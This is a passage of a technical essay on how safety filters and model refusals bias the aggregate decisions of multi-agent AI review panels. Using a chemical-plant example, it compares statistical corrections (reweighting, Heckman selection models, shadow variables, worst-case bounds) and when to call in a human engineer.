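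*Inherited error* existed before the filter acted. *Composition shift* occurs when the filter changes how many advertisements fall in each group, which changes the weight of the existing errors. *Residual shift* occurs within groups, when the filter keeps advertisements that are more or less relevant than others with the same score.

| Region | Inherited error | Composition shift | Residual shift | Total |
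|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −7.5 | −7.3 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −7.0 | −7.8 |

(Figures are in percentage points, and rounding explains the small differences in the totals.)

Nearly all of the error is residual shift. The shift is negative, so the advertisements that passed the filter were less relevant than their scores indicated. Retraining the model to improve its calibration would have removed almost none of the error, because its scores were about right before filtering.

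Calibrated scores stay calibrated after filtering if, among items with the same score, survival is uncorrelated with the outcome. This condition holds for the score-only filters mentioned earlier. It also holds for filters that use only information the model had, provided the model used all of it perfectly.

Somani and colleagues tested these conditions by simulating filters on two public datasets of user behaviour, keeping a tenth of the items each time. When the filter and the model had the same information, the average gap shifted by 39 to 81 basis points, because no real model uses its information perfectly. When the filter had information the model lacked, the shift on one dataset grew to about 700 basis points. The direction of the shift was hard to predict. On the other dataset, the gap moved the same way whether the filter favoured the items it ranked highest or lowest.

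Safety classifiers resemble the better-informed filter in the study because they read whole reviews. That part of the study should apply to agent panels, as should the practice of checking scores where the aggregator uses them instead of where the subagent writes them. The effect shouldn't be assumed to be the same size, since nobody has measured it for safety filters.

### Recalibrating on the survivors

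Microsoft corrected the model's scores without changing the model or the filters. Somani and colleagues took about 500,000 labelled advertisements that had passed the filters in an earlier week and fitted a curve that maps each score to the relevance rate observed at that score. The curve could not fall as the score increased, so it never reversed a ranking.

They then applied the correction to new scores just before the auction in a 20-day randomised test covering 5% of searches in the two regions. Calibration error before the auction fell from 784 to 314 basis points in one region and from 809 to 234 in the other, reductions of 60% and 71%. Ad coverage, the share of searches' advertising space that the system filled, fell by 3.1% and 9.2%. People clicked slightly more often on the remaining ads, and revenue did not change significantly. The correction changes which ads win, so someone has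 to refit the curve as the system changes.

A plant would struggle to copy this because recalibration needs labelled outcomes. Serious accidents are rare, and when the plant halts a change, nobody learns whether it would have caused one. Expert verdicts on old cases could serve as labels, as the relevance rubric did at Microsoft, but the plant would have hundreds of them at best.

Recalibrated scores can also match the overall accident rate perfectly while the plant keeps making the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 past changes had a surviving mean of 0.05. The filter blocked nothing in 900 of them, and 4% of those led to accidents. It blocked three reviews in each of the other 100, and 14% of those led to accidents. The overall accident rate is 5%, so the recalibration curve leaves 0.05 unchanged, and the plant goes ahead with all 1,000 changes, including 100 that it should have halted. The curve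 has to use the number of blocked reviews as well as the score.

### Learning from chance refusals

When the model itself refuses, there is no blocked text to audit, but it may have answered the same prompt in another run. This happens regularly at nonzero temperature. In one of Kireyev's logs, GPT-4 Turbo received the same request for an episode of a cartoon series ten times, refusing nine times and answering once.

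Kireyev uses such accidents as a natural experiment on how refusals affect users. He starts with prompts that show some sign of risk and has another model label whether each first response was a refusal. He then compares how often people sent another message when near-identical prompts were refused and when they were not. A second calculation uses every conversation and adjusts for the prompt's content and risk score. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with precise enough results, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

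Among risky prompts to the model Koala-13b, people were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjustment reduced this gap to about 3 points. People who send the riskiest prompts tend to leave early anyway. A developer who compares the decisions of panels with and without refusals will likewise mistake the effect of the prompts for the effect of the refusals, unless the panels had the same prompts.

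The design assumes that, once the analyst has accounted for the prompt and its risk score, nothing else influences both the refusal and the user's reaction. It also assumes that every prompt had some chance of being answered and some of being refused, and that one conversation doesn't affect another. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, though the interval included zero. Many of these people were trying again, and 41% of their next messages were blank. An analyst could misread a panel's log in the same way if it listed automatic retries as separate calls.

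When a model refuses predictably, there is little to compare. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of its risky prompts, and its estimated chance of refusal was above 90% for nearly half of the prompts, so Kireyev left it out of the main results. The strictest filters, which a developer would most like to check, can be the hardest to study this way.

Developers can also create the variation by repeating a prompt. Larsen found that for Llama 3.1 8B, a single try matched the majority result of repeated tries 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Estimating a prompt's pass probability takes more runs than finding its usual result. If the true probability is 0.6, 20 runs give a standard error of 0.11. Houseman recounts that Politz and Simmons used a similar estimate in surveys, asking people how often they were at home and giving more weight to those who were rarely in. This weighting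 can't correct for people who are never in or for prompts that the model always refuses.

Kireyev measured users' behaviour, not group decisions. The design could be applied to a panel by taking its final decision as the outcome, since the panel reaches one even when a subagent refuses. But we would then have to assume that a refusal doesn't depend on what the subagent was about to say, which is the point in doubt.

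In the retry example, the chlorine-tank reviewer's runs that pass the filter average 0.10, while every blocked run contains a 0.30. If the other nine subagents average 0.05, each block lowers the panel's mean from 0.075 to 0.05, but the comparison based on passing runs suggests a drop from only 0.055. Repeating the prompt more often makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it, unless the developer keeps the blocked runs and has someone read a random sample of them.

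## Correcting the aggregate when blocked outputs cannot be seen

When there is no blocked text to audit, the developer has to make an assumption about what the missing outputs contained. Survey statisticians and economists have developed several methods for correcting the aggregate in this situation. Some assume enough to produce a single corrected number, while worst-case bounds assume almost nothing and produce only a range.

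### Weighting the surviving outputs

*Inverse-probability weighting* makes each surviving output count for similar outputs that the filter blocked. Let p be an output's pass probability, estimated from recorded facts such as the subagent's role. The corrected mean is

Σ (Y / p) / Σ (1 / p)

where both sums run over the survivors. Suppose the chemical plant's four highest estimates (0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40) come from hazard analysts, and only the one who said 0.10 gets past the filter. One hazard analyst in four passed, so that estimate counts four times. The other six reviewers all passed and count once each, and their estimates add up to 0.25. The weighted mean is (0.25 + 4 × 0.10) / 10 = 0.065.

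This is better than the unweighted 0.05 but far short of the full panel's 0.125, and the plant still goes ahead. Weighting gives the hazard analysts their proper share of the panel, but it assumes the three missing analysts would have agreed with the one who got through. If the filter had kept one analyst at random, the weighted mean would have been 0.065, 0.105, 0.145 or 0.185, which average exactly 0.125. The method therefore works if blocking does not depend on content within each group, which is the missing-at-random assumption again.

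The pipeline has to record the grouping facts for blocked outputs as well as for survivors, and every group needs at least one survivor. The second requirement can conflict with choosing groups that make the assumption believable. Suppose the log also shows that only the three blocked analysts had opened the file on reactor overheating. Grouping by that file makes the assumption much easier to believe, but it leaves their group with no surviving outputs to weight.

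Large weights also make the result unstable. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each survivor's weight. For the plant it is 100/22, so the seven survivors give about as much information as 4.5 equally weighted ones. In the study of users' reactions to refusals, Kireyev kept every estimated probability between 0.02 and 0.98, so that no weight could exceed 50, and required an effective sample of at least 100 refused conversations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) takes a related approach to chatbot ratings. It groups conversations by topic and models which ones users choose to rate.

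Weighting is hard to test because the correct result is usually unknown. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, found a case where it is known. They studied whether a model's answer depends on the steps of a problem as it should, which some researchers check only on problems the model got right. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the model's new answer was correct. A program could solve every changed problem, so they could also score the problems the model had originally got wrong.

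GLM-5.3 handled the change correctly in 58.1% of the 515 problems it had first answered correctly, but in only 50.7% of all 1,000. Keeping only those 515 raised the score by 7.4 percentage points. Pan and Pan then tried to recover the 50.7% from the 515 alone, using weights based on the number of operations in each problem. Weighting removed 23% of the gap when they estimated the pass probability with a smooth curve, and 34% when they used a separate probability for each number of operations.

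Most of the gap remained because the selection also operated among problems of the same length. Among problems with seven operations, for example, GLM-5.3 handled the change in 40.5% of those it had first got right and 32.0% overall. Hazard analysts face the same problem. However, the selection rule here was correctness, and all the main results come from arithmetic, so the share of the gap that remains with a safety filter could be larger or smaller. In two of the four models tested, the original gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

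### Modelling the filter and the answer together

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction for selection that depends on something nobody recorded. It uses one equation for survival and another for the answer:

output survives if a + b·Z + u > 0

Y = m + e

Z is a recorded factor that affects blocking, such as the filter's threshold setting, and m is the full-panel mean, which can depend on recorded facts. The term u stands for everything unrecorded that affects whether an output survives the filter, and e stands for everything unrecorded that affects the answer. Heckman's model lets u and e have a correlation, r. If vivid hazard descriptions tend to come with high estimates and also tend to trigger the filter, r is negative.

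If u and e jointly follow a bell curve, and u has a standard deviation of 1, then

mean of survivors = m + r·σ·λ

where σ is the standard deviation of e. The term λ, called the *inverse Mills ratio*, is φ(k)/Φ(k) with k = a + b·Z, the same ratio that gave the mean after a filter removed the top of a bell curve. It is close to zero when nearly everything passes and grows as the filter gets stricter.

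Suppose a panel scores risk from 0 to 100, and its scores before filtering have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with r = −0.8. At a lenient setting that passes 84% of outputs, λ is 0.29 and the outputs that pass average 47.7. At a strict setting that passes half, λ is 0.80 and the average is 43.6. The developer knows the pass rates and these two averages, but not the mean before filtering. A line through the two averages, plotted against λ, falls 8 points per unit of λ. It reaches 50 at λ = 0, where the filter blocks nothing.

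Weighting can't do this, because any weighted average of 47.7 and 43.6 lies between them. A program could instead replace each missing score with the fitted model's expected score for blocked outputs, which is about 62 at the lenient setting.

This correction requires a Z that affects blocking without affecting the answer. A randomly varied threshold qualifies, as in the earlier comparison of strict and lenient settings. With only one setting, the developer would have a single average and could not separate m from the bias. Differences between topics don't solve this, because they alter both the pass rate and the true mean. The method then has to separate these two effects using only the assumed shape of the bell curve.

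A simulation in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) shows how much this matters. Some regions of the simulated data rarely entered the training set, partly because of hidden factors that had a correlation of 0.9 with the random part of the outcome. The table gives results for those regions. Coverage is the share of new outcomes that fell inside prediction intervals meant to contain 90% of them. Error is how far the average prediction was from the truth. For scale, the random part of the outcome had a standard deviation of 0.5.

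| Method | Coverage, with Z | Error, with Z | Coverage, without Z | Error, without Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 0.441 | 28.8% | – |
| Weighting by the true probabilities | 43.1% | 0.678 | – | – |
| Heckman, in two steps | 88.9% | 0.002 | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman, both equations at once | 89.1% | about 0 | 84.7% | 0.582 |

Weighting did worse than no correction because it gave the most weight to the rare survivors from the avoided regions, which had been selected largely because of unusual hidden factors. Howe had supplied the exact selection probabilities, so better estimates of them would not have helped.

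The 84.7% coverage in the last row is misleading. Without Z, the fitted models' predictions differed so much that their combined intervals were wide enough to contain most outcomes, although the average prediction was badly wrong. A developer who checked only coverage might think the correction had worked.

Howe also fitted Heckman's model to published benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to report and no variable serves as Z. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation hit its limit of 1 or −1, a known sign that the data cannot determine it. A developer who fitted the model to an ordinary panel log would probably see the same problem.

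The method suits a classifier whose threshold the developer controls. To avoid releasing anything the normal setting would block, the developer can randomise only towards stricter settings, but this loses more outputs and requires further extrapolation. Outages of a filter that fails open, such as Microsoft's, also provide variation because they let whole panels through unfiltered. Slow responses are less useful because the longest reviews may be the slow ones.

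A model's own refusals have no threshold to vary. Rewording the prompt can change the refusal rate, but it can also change the answer, so it doesn't qualify as Z.

The bell-curve assumption can also fail. The plant's estimates bunch near zero with a long tail, so a developer would at least convert them to log-odds first. Three or more threshold settings allow a rough check, because the survivors' averages should fall on one straight line when plotted against λ. In a test on wine ratings, Howe found that even a model trained on the complete data gave intervals that were too narrow, and attributed this to noise that didn't follow a bell curve. Howe's simulations used 2,000 data points each, so the method is suited to correcting a long-run average or learning how a filter typically behaves, and ten estimates from one afternoon are too few for it.

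### Using a proxy for the missing answer

A *shadow variable* is a proxy for the answer that the pipeline records for every output, including blocked ones. It must be related to the answer but, among outputs with the same answer, unrelated to whether the filter blocks them.

Suppose the plant collects 1,000 votes over a year. The filter blocks 220 of them, and the remaining votes are 330 to halt and 450 to proceed. The text of the blocked votes is gone, but the log still lists the files each subagent opened. A second model reads only those lists and labels each run "alarming" or "calm".

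| Label | Surviving halt votes | Surviving proceed votes | Blocked votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 264 | 90 | 176 |
| Calm | 66 | 360 | 44 |

Let w_H be the number of blocked halt votes for each surviving one, and w_P the same for proceed votes. If the label has no separate effect on blocking, these ratios are the same in both rows, so

264·w_H + 90·w_P = 176

66·w_H + 360·w_P = 44

The only solution is w_H = 2/3 and w_P = 0, which means the filter blocked two halt votes for every three that survived and blocked no proceed votes. The full count was therefore 550 to 450 for halting, although only 42% of the surviving votes were for halting.

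The labels are often wrong. A fifth of the halt votes came from runs labelled calm, but this doesn't bias the correction, because the same is true of the halt votes that survive the filter. The correction would be biased if the filter blocked halt votes more often when the files were alarming, which is quite possible if those files lead the subagent to write more dangerous detail. A negative solution for w_H or w_P would show that something is wrong, but a positive one doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

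The exact mean can be recovered only if the proxy distinguishes all the possible answers well enough. A yes-or-no label can do this for a vote, but generally not for a five-point scale, which gives five unknowns and only two equations. Chen and colleagues drop this requirement. Their *weak shadow variables* can be noisy or coarse, and their method finds the lowest and highest means that satisfy the equations. A good proxy makes this range narrower than the worst-case range, which is all that a useless proxy would give.

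They tested this on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, each with a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. They had language models play customers with different personalities and decide who would leave a rating, then hid the other ratings. They also prompted models to judge the conversations and used those judgments as proxies. Using a proxy narrowed the range for the average rating from 2.05 points to an average of 0.23, a reduction of 89%. The midpoint of the narrower range differed from the true average by 0.06 points on average.

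The judgments correlated only weakly with the ratings (average rank correlations of 0.29 to 0.39). Yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved gave the narrowest ranges. Telling the judge about the customer's personality could make its judgments more informative about the rating, but also more likely to reflect traits that affected whether the customer left one. Prompts written from a neutral auditor's viewpoint did better than prompts that imitated the customer.

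Chen and colleagues could check their assumption because models decided which ratings to hide. For every prompt, the chance of leaving a rating varied with the proxy by less than 0.045 on average among conversations with the same rating. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumption nearly holds, but not that the assumption holds for safety filters, which read the same alarming material that a proxy for risk would pick up. A developer who doubts the assumption can let the odds of blocking vary with the proxy by a chosen factor and see how quickly the range widens.

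Google's filter returns severity scores for text it has blocked, but using them as the proxy would directly break the assumption, because the filter acts on those scores. A fallback model that no filter blocks may be a better proxy. The mild fallback model in the earlier example was a poor substitute for the missing reviewers, but its mildness matters less in a proxy, provided it assesses the files each reviewer read, including reviewers whose reviews survived, and is no milder about blocked cases than about surviving ones with the same estimate. If all the subagents in a panel read the same files, however, the proxy can differ only between decisions.

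### Finding the worst case

Worst-case bounds fill every gap first with the lowest value the scale allows and then with the highest. Let f again be the share of outputs that survive, and let L and U be the ends of the scale. The full-panel mean must lie between

f · (mean of survivors) + (1 − f) · L

and

f · (mean of survivors) + (1 − f) · U

For the plant, this gives 0.035 if all three blocked reviewers estimated 0 and 0.335 if they all estimated 1. The threshold of 0.10 lies inside that range, so the surviving estimates aren't enough to decide whether to halt.

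The economist Charles Manski first proposed this analysis in 1989. For a probability, the range is as wide as the share of missing outputs, here 0.30. Adding more subagents doesn't narrow it if the filter blocks the same share. The analysis assumes only that the surviving values are right and that the log counts every blocked output.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, acknowledges that many scientists prefer an exact figure to a range, even when the figure has a weak basis. He calls this "incredible certitude" and blames it partly on incentives, since both the public and other scientists reward definite findings. He argues for ranges partly because people with opposing views can accept the same one. In the plant example, people who disagree about what the filter removes can all accept 0.035 to 0.335.

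Manski also objects to choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data. For the plant, the simplest explanation would be that the filter ignores content. He sees no good reason to think simple explanations are more often true, and asks whether choosing one leads to better decisions. An obvious objection to a range is that it doesn't tell the plant what to do.

A *tipping point* makes the range easier to use. If T is the threshold for halting, the decision changes when the blocked estimates average

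(T − f · mean of survivors) / (1 − f)

For the plant, this is (0.10 − 0.035) / 0.3 = 0.217. That is over four times the survivors' average and more than twice the highest surviving estimate, so an engineer who thought the filter blocked at random would go ahead. An engineer who knew that the filter reacts to detailed descriptions of sabotage might find 0.217 believable. The calculation doesn't settle their disagreement, but it lets them focus on whether 0.217 is plausible.

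Knowing only the direction of the bias can also help. If the engineers are confident that blocked reviews express at least as much concern on average as the others, the lower bound rises from 0.035 to 0.05. The plant can then safely halt whenever the surviving reviews alone average 0.10 or more, though this doesn't settle the present case.

Bounds work for votes and medians too. If the nine-agent panel loses two of its five halt votes, it has three votes to halt, four to proceed and two missing. Both missing votes could be for halting, so the majority is uncertain. An option's majority is certain only if its lead is larger than the number of missing votes. The median of the plant's ten estimates must lie between 0.035 and 0.055 whatever the blocked reviewers said. If the plant used the median, the filter could not have changed its decision.

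Filling gaps with typical answers is a much weaker check. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, drops refusals from its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question. The plant's most common surviving estimate is 0.05, and filling the three gaps with it gives a mean of 0.05 again. This does not confirm the earlier mean, because it assumes that the blocked estimates resembled the surviving ones.

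### What bounds do to real comparisons

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how often missing answers matter. Nine language models used different amounts of personal information to predict how 430 people had answered survey questions. The researchers tested in 270 comparisons whether one kind of information gave more accurate predictions than another. Some answers were missing or unreadable, so the main analysis used only questions with valid answers under both conditions being compared.

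In 117 comparisons, one condition appeared clearly better or worse, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. When the researchers let every missing answer have any error from 0 (exactly right) to 1 (as wrong as possible), 15 of the 117 comparisons no longer showed a clear difference.

In one of the affected results, Mistral's predictions seemed to get worse, by 0.015 and 0.012 in two runs, when it received a person's earlier survey answers and a summary of their self-description. Missing answers alone couldn't reverse this among the 430 people in the sample. But when Chidichimo and colleagues also allowed for sampling error, the change could be anywhere from an improvement of about 0.005 to a worsening of about 0.03.

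Most of the apparent findings survived because few answers were missing. Even on the question with the most gaps, a lottery question put to Grok, 187 of 216 simulated people had valid answers under both conditions. A filter that removed 30% of outputs would leave far more findings in doubt. The predictions also came from single models, and answers were missing for all kinds of reasons, so 15 in 117 does not estimate how often safety filters make a panel's decisions uncertain.

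The bounds are too wide to be useful when nearly all outputs are missing. In the same benchmark, the researchers asked models to rate themselves on the statement "Tell the truth", using a six-point scale. Gemma gave no rating in 478 of 512 cases, apparently because it read the statement as an instruction. Its average rating could therefore be almost anywhere on the scale, and the researchers reported no result for the set of questions that included this statement.

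Bounds also don't protect against recorded values that are wrong. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026) examined how long tool calls took in an AI agent system called Praxa. The durations of 448 out of 8,843 calls were missing, so the share that finished within any given time was uncertain by about 5 percentage points. But 121 of the recorded durations belonged to abandoned calls and were set to the database field's maximum value, about 25 days. They raised the recorded 99th percentile to that maximum, compared with 38 seconds for completed calls. Softened reviews cause the same problem in a panel, and weighting, Heckman's model and shadow variables also assume the surviving values are correct.

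### Choosing a method and calling in a person

The bounds should come first, since they need only the surviving outputs and a count of the missing ones. If the decision is the same at both bounds, the developer can act on it without knowing anything about the filter. The other methods are worth the effort only when the bounds lead to different decisions, or when the developer wants to know how a filter shifts decisions over a year.

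For long-run corrections, the choice depends on what the pipeline records and controls:

| Pipeline | Suitable method | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies' models, with different refusal rates | Weighting by model | Each model may refuse according to its own conclusion |
| A classifier with an adjustable threshold | Heckman's model, with random settings | The answers may not follow a bell curve |
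| Agents whose tool logs survive a block | Shadow variables | The filter may react to the same material as the proxy |
| A hosted model that refuses and leaves no other record | Worst-case bounds | The range may be too wide to use |

A developer who controls the classifier can usually keep the blocked text. Auditing a random sample of that text is then better than using Heckman's model, because it requires no assumption about how the answers are distributed. Neither auditing nor the other methods work for a synthesised report, so the program can only flag what is missing and pass the report to someone who can supply it.

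For a single decision, the natural rule is to call in a person whenever the bounds fall on both sides of the threshold. At the plant, one missing estimate out of ten can add as much as 0.10 to the mean, which equals the threshold, so the plant could never go ahead after a block without asking an engineer. If the filter blocked each output independently with a probability of 2%, 18% of decisions would have at least one block.

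The plant can reduce this by agreeing in advance on a ceiling, the highest estimate it would expect from a blocked review. Suppose the ceiling is 0.40 and the surviving reviews average 0.05. If one review is blocked, the mean could be at most 0.085, and the plant goes ahead. If two are blocked, the mean could be as high as 0.12, and the plant calls the engineer. At the same 2% block rate, only about 1.6% of decisions would have two or more blocks, though that figure would be higher if blocks tend to occur together. Because the ceiling is a judgment about text that nobody has read, people who know the hazards should set it, and they should do so before they see which way a particular decision is likely to go.

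The engineer needs to know how many reviews are missing, what they were about and how high their risk ratings would have to be to change the decision. Someone who sees only seven reassuring reviews has the same biased sample as the aggregator. If no blocked text exists, the engineer has to inspect the reactor files directly.

When nobody is available, the plant must still choose between going ahead and halting. *Minimax regret*, an established rule, picks the action whose worst possible mistake is smaller. A threshold of 0.10 implies that a needless halt costs a tenth as much as an accident. If we take the panel's full mean as the true risk, going ahead could be worse than halting by up to 0.335 − 0.10 = 0.235 of the cost of an accident. Halting could be worse than going ahead by at most 0.10 − 0.035 = 0.065, so the plant should halt. With one block and nine survivors averaging 0.05, the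 worst mistakes are 0.045 for going ahead and 0.055 for halting, so the plant should go ahead.
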